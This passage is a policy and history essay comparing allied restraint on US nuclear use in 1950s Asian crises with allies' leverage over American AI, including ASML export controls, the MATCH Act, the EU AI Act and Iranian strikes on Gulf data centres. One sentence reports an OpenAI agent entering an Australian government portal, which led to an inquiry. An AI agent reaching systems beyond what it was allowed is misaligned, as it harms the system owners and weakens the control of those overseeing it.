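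By arguing, drafting and voting, the allies had won a result that Washington had resisted for weeks. But Acheson gave way only after the Soviet foreign minister attacked the Indian plan, which convinced Acheson that the Communists would reject it and that the United States would lose nothing by supporting it. Washington consulted its allies much less on nuclear matters. Truman apparently told no ally about the bombs he sent to Guam in 1951. In February 1953 Eisenhower ruled out discussing nuclear weapons for Korea with the allies, and he did not tell Churchill how he might use them there until December, after the armistice.

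The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, puts less weight on what allies could withhold. By a taboo she means a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, as distinct from non-use itself. She looked for this belief in records of American decisions. Sometimes leaders worried about how other people would react if they broke the taboo, and sometimes they thought that using the bomb was wrong. She finds that Eisenhower and Dulles mostly had the first attitude. They deplored the taboo, but they took into account the anger that breaking it would cause among allies and the wider public.

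Tannenwald's strongest evidence comes from officials who wanted the taboo gone and so had no reason to exaggerate it. In August 1953 Admiral Radford complained that the United States was spending vast sums on nuclear weapons while "holding back on their use because of our concern for public opinion". She quotes Dulles as still saying two months later that "we must manage to remove the taboo".

Allied governments were only one source of that pressure. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and much of the anger American officials feared was in Asian countries that were not American allies. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) credits the taboo on nuclear use largely to a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed democracies, which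 included Britain after its first test in October 1952, resisted attempts to ban the bomb's use. British ministers conveyed their voters' fear of atomic war to Washington but did not campaign for a general prohibition.

Dingman and Rosemary Foot are more sceptical about how much the bomb mattered in Korea. In January 1956 *Life* magazine published Dulles's claim that he had hastened the armistice by giving China an "unmistakable warning" of nuclear attack. According to Barnes, both historians argue that any such threats were at most implicit, may never have reached the Chinese leaders and probably had no effect on them. They add that negotiators had already settled the dispute over prisoners. Dingman considers what Dulles told Nehru in Delhi in May 1953 fairly mild. Dulles said that if the talks failed, the United States would probably make a stronger military effort, which might well widen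 the area of fighting. He also said that only "crazy people" could think the United States wanted to prolong the war. When Nehru raised the danger again the next day, Dulles let the subject drop.

Dingman concludes that Washington never came close to using the bomb on the Korean battlefield. He thinks both administrations respected allied concerns to some degree but did not treat them as absolute obstacles. In July 1950 Acheson softened and even defied British objections, while in 1953 Dulles held back in deference to nervous allies, especially the British.

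If Dingman is right, the allies had little to prevent in Korea, which counts against the claim that Attlee or Churchill stopped the Americans when they were close to using nuclear weapons. But American officials may not have come that close partly because they expected their allies to object. State Department officials gave that reason, among others, when they rejected atomic use in mid-November 1950, two weeks before Truman's press conference.

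### Other reasons for restraint

The generals' main argument against using the bomb in Korea was that the country offered few good targets. Tannenwald notes that their views about targets tended to match their views about the bomb. MacArthur and the weapons specialists wanted to use it and saw suitable targets, while the Joint Chiefs were reluctant and saw hardly any. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins University research group told MacArthur that there were many large targets, but that American forces were poorly prepared to attack them. That autumn, Operation Hudson Harbor confirmed how hard it was to locate massed troops in time. These difficulties help explain restraint inside Korea, but not towards China, where the Joint Chiefs thought atomic weapons would be highly effective.

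The shortage of bombs mattered mainly under Truman, when the chiefs did not want to use bombs in Asia that they might need in Europe. By 1953 the stockpile had grown. Tannenwald puts it at 1,187 bombs, and Dingman cites a handwritten figure of 1,600 on a Pentagon document from that June. Eisenhower had enough for Korea, though his commanders still worried about using too many against China.

Historians disagree about how much American leaders feared Soviet entry into the war. Tannenwald thinks that they expected Moscow to avoid a global war until it was stronger, and that in 1953 public opinion worried Eisenhower and Dulles far more than retaliation did. This is hard to reconcile with the minutes of 20 May 1953, which show Eisenhower preoccupied with a possible Soviet air attack on Japan. Fear of the Soviet Union is also difficult to separate from concern for allies, because Soviet bombers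 could reach Japanese and European cities much more easily than American ones.

Some leaders also had scruples of their own. Truman came to see atomic bombs as "weapons of last resort", according to History News Network. He later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Dean Rusk, who ran the State Department's Far East bureau in 1950, told a story in which General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief, dropped the biggest conventional bomb in the arsenal on a large dam on the Yalu River and barely marked it. Vandenberg reported that only nuclear weapons could destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use them. This is the closest thing to a presidential refusal in the Truman years, and Rusk did not mention allies when he told the story.

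These are memories, though, and they flatter the men concerned. Dingman's evidence suggests that Truman considered atomic weapons before China intervened, although Matray (2021), in *US Entry into the Korean War*, writes that he did not consider them until then. On 25 June 1950, the first Sunday of the war, Truman asked whether American aircraft could destroy Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could, with atomic bombs, and Truman ordered plans for such an attack in case the Soviet Union joined the fighting. Nobody in the room objected, on the allies' behalf or for any other reason. Truman's scruples made him reluctant to use the bomb but did not stop him from preparing to use it.

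### The crises compared

| Crisis | Did an ally object beforehand? | Did leaders cite allies in secret? | Did a plan change? | Did a moment of decision arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, winter 1950–51 | Yes | Yes | No; officials had already rejected use short of a disaster | No; the front stabilised |
| Korea, April 1951 | Only to wider bombing; apparently no ally knew of the bombs on Guam | Yes, but about diplomacy, not the bombs | No | No; the feared air attack never came |
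| Korea, spring 1953 | To a wider war, but not to the atomic plan, which they had not seen | Yes, repeatedly | No; the council endorsed the course allies would like least | No; the armistice came first |
| Planning for a renewed Korean war, December 1953 to January 1954 | Yes, at Bermuda | Yes | Yes; Eisenhower approved narrower limits on targets | No; the armistice held |
| Indochina, spring 1954 | Yes, to intervention | Yes | Yes, for conventional intervention; there was no settled atomic plan | On intervention, yes; on the bomb, no |
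| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | Yes, to war over the islands | Yes | In part; Dulles dropped an open guarantee but Chiang kept a private one | No; China offered talks |
| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | Britain urged restraint in private | Yes | Yes, but before Dulles reported the warning about Japan | In part; Eisenhower withheld advance authority, and no assault came |

An ally's objection before a possible nuclear strike is good evidence of what the ally wanted, but not that the objection restrained the United States. Attlee, for example, flew to Washington to prevent a strike that nobody was preparing. The absence of an objection is even less informative, because American leaders did not tell their allies about the plans those allies had most reason to oppose.

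Remarks made in secret are better evidence than public ones, because a president might praise his allies in public to please them but had no such motive in the National Security Council. Officials there were still trying to win arguments, though, and anyone who disliked a plan could add allied opinion to the case against it. Their remarks are evidence that they expected colleagues to take that opinion seriously, but do not establish what the president would have decided if nobody had mentioned the allies.

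Changes to war plans are the closest thing we have to a measure of allied influence, because someone had to rewrite the orders. The clearest nuclear example is from the winter of 1953–54. Eisenhower also removed atomic strikes from the draft orders of August 1958, but he already doubted the value of the islands, so allied pressure may not have been the reason. Even a change that allies helped bring about might not have lasted through a war, since LeMay's staff kept preparing attacks on Chinese cities after the council had tried to limit them.

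The last column is the hardest to reconcile with any strong claim for the allies, because events repeatedly removed the need to decide. In *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, the economist asks whether Eisenhower was really ready to use nuclear weapons to defend Quemoy or Taiwan, and answers that he turned out not to have to. The same is true of the earlier crises. Nobody can show that dependence on allies prevented nuclear use, because no president reached the point of wanting to order a strike and being held back by how allies would react. The evidence supports only the smaller claim that concern about allies made officials slower to propose using the bomb and on one occasion helped to reduce the number of targets they planned to hit.

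### Excuses, delays and forgiveness

Sceptics can object even to that smaller claim, because officials who disliked a plan for other reasons may have used the risk of losing allies as an excuse or an extra argument. General Collins opposed atomic weapons in Korea on military grounds, and Dingman reports that he attached so many conditions to the Joint Chiefs' paper of May 1953 that they virtually ruled out battlefield use there. General Bradley told the council in April 1953 that the best course in Korea was "to drag our feet".

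But the excuse theory does not fit Eisenhower and Dulles in the spring of 1953, when they wanted more freedom to use the bomb and spoke of allied and world opinion as an obstacle. The theory is more convincing for that December, when Dulles's department already preferred a limited attack and he needed an argument against the Joint Chiefs. Even then, the argument worked only because Eisenhower believed he might lose the allies.

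Another objection is that the allies merely delayed a decision. Dulles wanted to wear down the taboo, and Eisenhower hoped to accustom the allies to the idea of an atomic offensive before it began. On this view, both men kept the plan and were waiting for opinion to improve. Tannenwald answers that the taboo "bought time for other things to happen". Stalin died in March 1953, his successors wanted calmer relations with the West, and the Chinese accepted terms within weeks of the council's May discussion. Because the delay lasted until the war ended, it had the same effect as a refusal.

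The allies were responsible for only part of the delay. The Joint Chiefs' plan required a year of preparation regardless of allied opinion, and Pentagon officials disagreed about how to use the bomb. But Barnes's account suggests that the allies also helped to end the war. He argues that the Indian resolution they had defended against Acheson provided the means of settling the dispute over prisoners, and that Eisenhower's administration eventually reached the same conclusion. If so, the allies' most useful contribution to nuclear restraint in Korea may have been a compromise about prisoners of war, which removed the reason to use the bomb. The compromise still needed Soviet and Chinese agreement, which no Western ally could supply.

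Walter Bedell Smith and Admiral Burke raised a third objection at the time. They expected the allies to complain and then come back once the United States had won. Schelling goes further and suggests that European governments might have approved of some strikes, such as short-range weapons used only to defend Quemoy, against invading troops at sea or on beaches with no civilians. This is plausible, because much of what the allies feared was a wider war and the destruction of cities, and such a strike might have seemed to risk neither.

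Smith's forecast, however, assumed a quick and limited war, although he thought Soviet intervention probable. If the fighting had spread, the United States would have needed its allies' bases immediately, before the allies had forgiven it. This objection is weaker for a small strike that ended a crisis in a few days. Allies who depended on American protection might well have protested but stayed in the alliance, and a president who expected this had less reason to hold back.

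### Pressure and a president's own wishes

On 28 April 1953 Eisenhower and the National Security Council discussed how to impress the Communists with American resolve. He rejected a proposal to fake a build-up of troops in Korea. He preferred to let enemy intelligence officers piece together hints that the Pentagon was taking custody of atomic weapons, so that they would think they had uncovered a secret. He said this would avoid "unduly alarming our allies or our own people". Dingman finds no sign that anyone carried out the scheme.

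Eisenhower was so discreet because he wanted to keep the alliance calm for his own purposes. No ally had asked him to do this, and he could change his mind without breaking a promise or losing anything an ally had threatened to withhold. By contrast, Britain's refusal to join a war in Indochina a year later was another government's decision, and Eisenhower had to deal with it whether or not he cared about British feelings.

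Most of the evidence from the council's minutes falls between these two cases. Eisenhower feared losing the Europeans in May 1953, and Dulles worried about the bases in Japan in September 1958. These allies had something to withhold, so more than goodwill was involved. But American officials were the ones who imagined or reported the threats, and their estimates of what an ally would do could change without the ally's knowledge.

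A president who values an alliance may also try to reduce how often he needs his allies' permission. In June 1953, a few weeks after telling the council how desperately he needed the Europeans, Eisenhower approved a Pentagon proposal to store atomic weapons overseas, on ships or at bases where the United States alone could decide to put them.

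## What allies supply to American AI, 2022–2026

American AI companies would find it much harder than Eisenhower did to depend less on foreigners. Firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make machines, materials and chips that American factories cannot yet supply in the quantities the AI companies need. Some of these firms hold a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain that very few suppliers control and that is slow to replace. Since 2022 the Dutch government in particular has learned how much influence a chokepoint gives it in Washington.

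### From a Dutch machine to an American data centre

Nvidia and other American companies design most of the processors that train and run advanced AI models, but they pay other companies to manufacture them. A factory builds the circuits in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and projects a pattern of light onto it. It then washes away the photoresist that the light has softened and etches the surface underneath. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer circuits.

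The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. It also dominates the market for an older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where its only competitor is Nikon of Japan. These shares come from *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a personal blog post by Dylan, a former policy official at Britain's AI Security Institute who interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials.

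An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, heating them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. The light source alone has more than 450,000 components, and the German company Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors that guide the light. Dylan cites estimates that the technology cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. Researchers were working on it in the 1990s, and chipmakers began using it in volume only around 2019, so a new competitor would probably need many years. Canon has tried stamping circuits onto wafers instead, but has not solved the problem of the stamps wearing out.

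ASML also depends on the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, and ASML makes the machines under a licence from the American Department of Energy. ASML also has a large research site in Connecticut and makes inspection tools in California. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries to American customers or their suppliers, Washington could cut off ASML's supply of light sources.

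Japanese companies make most of the photoresist for advanced chips, and Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that apply and develop it. A chipmaker that switched suppliers would have to test the new photoresist at length before trusting it in production, and few companies elsewhere could supply the volume. Japanese toolmakers also use American parts and software, which gives Washington legal power over their exports similar to its power over ASML's.

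Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all the leading AI processors. It announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there more than four years later, while keeping its newest processes in Taiwan. The United States would need many such factories to replace those in Taiwan, and each would probably take about as long. But TSMC relies on American manufacturing tools and design software, and on orders from American companies. Taiwan has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980, but it counts on American arms, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion. Withholding chips would therefore put Taiwan's own protection at risk.

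Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that it can fetch data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Washington could turn to Micron, but the company would need years to build enough capacity, and many of its factories are in Asia. The Korean companies use American tools, and South Korea relies on American troops and nuclear weapons for its defence.

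Data-centre sites are easier to replace. American companies build abroad to be near customers and to find land, power and investors, but they could find these at home or in another country at some extra cost. Foreign customers also help pay for new models. A developer that lost them would lose revenue but could continue its work as long as it could raise funds elsewhere.

### Dutch machines for China, 2022–2024

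In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington could not simply impose changes on Dutch export policy, "because the Americans need us too". To keep China from making advanced chips, the Biden administration had restricted American toolmakers the month before and was asking allies to restrict theirs. China already could not buy ASML's EUV machines. The Dutch government had withdrawn the licence to export them there in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026). The new dispute was about immersion DUV machines, which Chinese factories could still use to make fairly advanced chips.

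| Date | Government | Action |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | Both | Reach an unpublished deal to limit DUV exports to China |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Begins requiring licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines (NXT:2000i and later) |
| October 2023 | United States | Claims authority over two older models (NXT:1970i and 1980i) if they are for advanced chip production |
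| Around the end of 2023 | Netherlands | Partly revokes a licence for shipments to China |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of the two older models |
| December 2024 | United States | Extends its controls to ASML machines re-exported from third countries |

The Dutch government presented its export rules as its own decision. In a March 2023 letter to parliament, quoted in WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023), ministers said they wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Schreinemacher cited national security when she published the rules in June, and the government's announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), called them "country-neutral". But Dylan's interviews with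 former officials generally supported the view that The Hague would not have acted when it did without American pressure. One American said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

The Dutch arguably had some leverage. Washington put its own companies at a disadvantage when it restricted them in October 2022. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official responsible, said publicly that allies had wanted to see that the United States had "skin in the game". The restrictions also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese firms manage without EUV. ASML then used the months between the January deal and the Dutch rules to sell to China, whose share of its immersion DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023.

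Dylan thinks this shows less than it seems to. American officials would not have imposed the October restrictions unless they expected them to hurt Chinese chip production, and the two governments had agreed the timetable of the January deal in advance. When Washington learned how many machines ASML was shipping under Dutch licences that autumn, it complained, and the Dutch government cut back the licences. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) says that the revocation affected a small number of customers in China. An ally has to control a company before it can use it as leverage, and the scale of ASML's sales had surprised Dutch ministers too. Rutte reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive.

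Washington's strongest tool was its claim to legal authority over foreign-made products. It normally claims this authority only if American content makes up more than a set share of a product's value, but in October 2023 it reduced that share to zero for the two older DUV models. Overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine aligns one layer of a chip with the layer below, separated the new American controls from the existing Dutch ones. The Dutch already controlled machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better, and the Americans now claimed authority over those between 1.5 and 2.4.

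Eleven months later the Dutch recovered the right to decide on licences by adopting the range that the Americans had already set. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company could then apply to The Hague instead of Washington. ASML called this a "technical change" and expected no effect on its finances. The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, said "I am making this decision for our safety", as quoted in Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government*.

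### What the Dutch case shows about pressure on Washington

In these negotiations the United States made the request and the Netherlands decided whether to agree. To restrain American use of AI, allies would have to ask Washington to give something up and threaten to withhold machines if it refused. No Dutch minister is known to have tried this, so the case is indirect evidence.

Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington can control foreign goods made with American technology or software. Officials could have used it against ASML from the start, and one called it a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked why they waited, some said they had worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products, but most often they cited the value of the alliance. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has said publicly that with allies "you work with them rather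 than coerce them". None of the officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

These are recollections by an unstated number of officials, who had little reason to admit that they feared what the Dutch might do. They were also describing a threat that nobody had made. Attlee did not mention the English airfields in December 1950, and an ally cannot expect the other side to weigh its strongest leverage if it never mentions it. But the officials' answers fit the pattern of the 1950s, when presidents held back partly because they valued an alliance. Several officials thought in hindsight that they should have pushed the Dutch harder, which suggests that a later administration with less regard for allies would not need to change much to do so.

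Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if it controls something the leading power cannot easily replace, would lose less than the leading power if supplies stopped, and can withstand retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition. It probably fails the other two, since ASML sells almost everything it makes in Asia and the United States and, by Casteels's account, earned less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue in Europe. Washington could also retaliate through finance or defence.

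Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels research institute Bruegel argue, according to Casteels, that Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation against China. Casteels replies that export control is a national power under European law, so the Americans can deal with one capital at a time. Proposals for joint bargaining by middle powers are meant to address this weakness.

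Another difficulty is that an embargo would take effect slowly. If ASML stopped delivering new machines, TSMC would keep making chips on the ones it had. Withholding maintenance would hurt sooner, but still slowly. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article from a Dutch technology news site, estimates that it would take 12 to 18 months for Chinese factories' output of usable chips to fall. It also reports that two Chinese memory companies have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. American suppliers with some warning could presumably do the same. A Dutch embargo would therefore have little effect on a decision Washington meant to take within weeks, whereas a British prime minister who closed the airfields in 1951 would have affected American war plans that day.

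### The MATCH Act and the Dutch objection, 2026

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to extend the restrictions to nearly all of ASML's immersion DUV machines and to maintenance of those already in China. The original bill would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, published in the Hindustan Times in December, gives the period as eight months. If allies did not adopt the rules in time, Washington would apply the foreign direct product rule to any machine containing even one American component. China accounted for about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

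Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, by then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on 12 May that the Netherlands broadly shared its partners' security concerns about chip technology, but that every country was responsible for its own export controls (*Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, 2026). He opposed the bill's reach beyond American borders and had told Congress and the administration so. He, the prime minister and the foreign minister had also raised the issue while accompanying the Dutch king and queen on a visit to the United States.

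Members of parliament then asked what the government could do about it. Sjoerdsma replied on 15 June, in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)* (2026), that European law offered various ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but he declined to speculate about using them or to predict how China would respond. He noted that a Chinese decree allowed countermeasures against foreigners who helped to enforce such rules, so a Dutch company that complied with American rules might face countermeasures in China.

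Eight days later Sjoerdsma was in Washington to see the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress. "It's exceptional that I'm coming here to broadly outline our concerns to Congress," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. He wanted any restrictions to be voluntary. Like Casey and Spender over Quemoy, he tried persuasion, and as far as the public record shows he made no threat.

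By November the Dutch had more support. Sjoerdsma raised the bill with other European trade ministers in Brussels at the end of the month, and said afterwards they had agreed that a common European response would be important if it passed. He saw no need yet to say what it would be. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said he had told Lutnick that controls between allies should be agreed, not imposed. Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*, a Romanian news report, adds that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

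Congress moved first, in early December, when the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks. The bill had not yet become law. Negotiators had softened its section on maintenance, so companies would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so.

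This change helped ASML, whose finance chief had estimated that a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. The Dutch may have helped bring it about, but American toolmakers such as Applied Materials earn an even larger share of their revenue in China and had their own reasons to lobby. The change left the final decision to Washington, and by early December the Dutch had won nothing on the principle they cared about most, their right to make their own export rules.

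### Regulators, customers and access to models

The European Union can affect American developers more directly, because they want to sell there. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model in the EU or withdraw it.

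The EU's AI Act gives the Commission real power over American companies, and a developer might change a model everywhere to avoid making a separate European version. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Like the 1952 agreement on the British bases, it covers what happens on the ally's territory. The Commission could use it to keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but not to stop the Pentagon from using the same model in Asia.

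Australia began an inquiry after an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, entered a government portal. An inquiry can establish what happened and embarrass the company. To apply more pressure, Australia would have to limit OpenAI's business there, but the Australian market is much smaller than Europe's.

Withdrawing a model from the market also hurts the people who use it, and Washington has shown that it can cut off its allies' access first. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States, and the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Casteels, who is writing to persuade Europeans of their dependence, says Washington lifted the restrictions after negotiating with the company, and does not credit European governments with any role.

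The episode is some evidence against the view that foreign customers will restrain the United States. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want them back, which may have helped to end the suspension. But the government had been willing to cut them off, and the company and its users bore the loss.

Washington also has leverage over allies that want to run their own models, since they need American-designed chips. A second bill attached to the defence package would make the Commerce Department require that advanced AI chips sent abroad be trackable. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced in the same week that cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that lets American auditors locate their processors. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China, but Washington would also learn a good deal about which chips its allies have.

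### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres

The United Arab Emirates spent years persuading American officials to sell it the best AI chips, and the Trump administration gave it the same access as European countries. In May 2025, while Trump was in Abu Dhabi, its leaders presented plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the capacity.

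On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that if one fails, the others keep running, but the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones. Several large Emirati banks reported disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon ran American military work there. Amazon declined to comment, and an air force contractor said classified work stayed in facilities inside the United States. In July the Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's Bahrain hub again, this time with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

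More than six months after the first strikes, Amazon had restored only five services at each location, and well over a hundred at each remained disrupted, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times. In September, Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers had permanently lost their data.

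The Gulf states were in something like the position of East Anglia in 1950, since American installations on their soil had become targets in a war that Washington helped to start. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, far more than it fired at Israel. The data centres were only part of the reason, since most of these weapons must have been aimed at other targets.

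The hosts had less leverage than Britain did, however. Attlee's government could in principle have grounded the American bombers that would have carried out the attack. Closing a commercial data centre in Bahrain would not have stopped American aircraft from bombing Iran. Amazon could also tell its clients to move their data to other regions, and the UAE relaxed its strict rules on keeping data in the country so that some clients could do so.

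By September OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi complex, according to people familiar with the matter. Emirati officials have suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them, which would add to a cost already estimated at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. Amazon and Microsoft still planned to open sites in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. But Gulf governments that had offered American companies cheap energy and easy construction now had to persuade them that the data centres would survive an attack. This left the governments in a weak position to demand a say in how anyone used the computers.

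## Would allies have comparable leverage over an AI-dominant state?

No state yet has a lead in AI that others could not match, but the American government wants one. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world. It says the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance", partly through technology exports. Allies' influence over how Washington used such a lead would depend on what they can withhold now and how much of it would still matter once the United States had pulled ahead.

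### From uranium to chips

An ally can still withhold the same four things it could in the 1950s, but legal consent and territory give it less control over AI than they gave Britain over American nuclear weapons.

| What an ally can withhold | The bomb, 1943–1958 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal consent | The Quebec clause until 1948; joint decision over British airfields from 1952 | European rules for models sold in Europe, which exempt military use |
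| Territory | Airfields that American bombers needed to reach the Soviet Union | Data-centre sites, which companies could replace at some cost |
| Troops and political support | Contingents in Korea and votes at the United Nations | The same, plus military data and help in restricting China |
| The alliance itself | Europe and Japan as outposts against the Soviet Union | Partners against China, some of which could supply China instead |

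Allies' most valuable assets are now their chipmaking machines, chips and memory. The closest precedent is the uranium that Britain gave up in 1948, along with its veto, in return for technical information. A newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, proposes a similar trade for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which matter in AI but cannot match the United States or China. These countries would keep supplying chips, and Washington would guarantee them access to the most capable American models. This might make them richer and safer but, like the 1948 arrangement, it would give them a share of the technology and no say in how the United States used its own.

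### Gradual use and delivered chips

A nuclear strike begins with one order, and the whole world would soon know about it. Truman could send bombs to Guam in secret, but his allies would have noticed if he had dropped one. An ally that feared a strike could object beforehand and punish the United States afterwards. AI has many uses, most of them small. American officials might use the same model to choose targets, break into foreign networks and design weapons, and expand each use over several months, so allies might never have a clear occasion to object.

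Allies that supply chips would also have to act earlier than Britain would have. Britain could have closed its airfields on the day of an attack, but a chip that has reached an American data centre keeps working even if its makers' governments object. Allies could slow the growth of American computing power by withholding new chips, but they could not stop an operation that used the existing stock.

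Forethought proposes that allies demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if Washington cut off their access to AI. It also mentions building data centres where other countries could easily attack them, such as in space. Either would let allies act during a crisis, as Britain could by withholding its key to the Thor missiles. But those missiles were in England, and it is hard to imagine American senators letting foreigners disable computers on American soil when their predecessors in 1947 would not tolerate a British veto that existed only on paper.

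An ally might do better to supply something its partner needs continuously, as *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) recommends. In March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered allies millions of drone videos and other battlefield data for training military AI. Partners may train models on the videos but may not take the videos away, so they have to keep dealing with his ministry to get new ones.

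By this standard the United States has the better position, because it provides its models as a continuing service that it can switch off. When Washington tried to cut off foreign users in June 2026, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). If companies learn to make that check, Washington could cut off its allies with much less disruption at home.

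### China, and the need for allies

The Soviet Union made American allies valuable in the 1950s, and China now gives Washington a similar reason to need them. Forethought thinks it is unclear whether the United States or China will first develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It also thinks the United States may need its allies' help to develop it first.

It therefore suggests that allies prepare an alternative. If Washington denied them its best models and Beijing offered its own, they could sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of to the United States. Forethought admits that this is far outside current political debate. Switching would be hardest for Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which rely on American protection. The threat could also backfire, because a president who expected to lose his allies anyway might see less reason for restraint, as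 Eisenhower's remarks to Stassen in 1954 suggest.

The rivalry with China may not last, and a decisive American victory would reduce Washington's need for allies. Advanced AI might also reduce several kinds of dependence on them at once. Longer-range bombers and missiles made foreign airfields less necessary, but they did not replace allied armies or votes. Autonomous weapons could take over work that allied soldiers do, and AI systems could replace allied engineers and help American companies learn to make what they now import.

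Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gives a reason to think this would take time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, he suggests that a factory able to act on an AI system's designs and report back the results may be almost as hard to build as the AI itself. Europe, Japan and South Korea have many of the factories and skilled workers that could do this. He thinks American investors noticed this before the countries themselves did, and he advises governments to stop those investors from buying the best manufacturers cheaply.

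### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the time needed to replace allied supplies matters. Suppose a leading state wants to do something its allies oppose. It can estimate what defying them would cost:

expected cost = yearly value of allied supplies × years needed to replace them × chance that allies withhold them

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. If the allies' supplies are worth 100 a year and would take 5 years to replace, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the allies withhold them, the leading state's expected loss is 100 × 5 × 0.4 = 200. If AI reduces the replacement time to 1 year, and the allies have come to depend so heavily on American models that the chance falls to 20 per cent, the expected loss is 100 × 1 × 0.2 = 20. If the leading state expects to gain 60 from its action, the allies deter it only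 in the first case, although their supplies are worth the same each year in both.

The lowest chance of withholding that would deter the leader is the gain divided by the total value at risk. When replacement takes five years, this is 60 ÷ 500, or 12 per cent, so even a fairly doubtful threat is enough. When replacement takes one year, it is 60 per cent, so the leader would have to believe that the allies were more likely than not to withhold.

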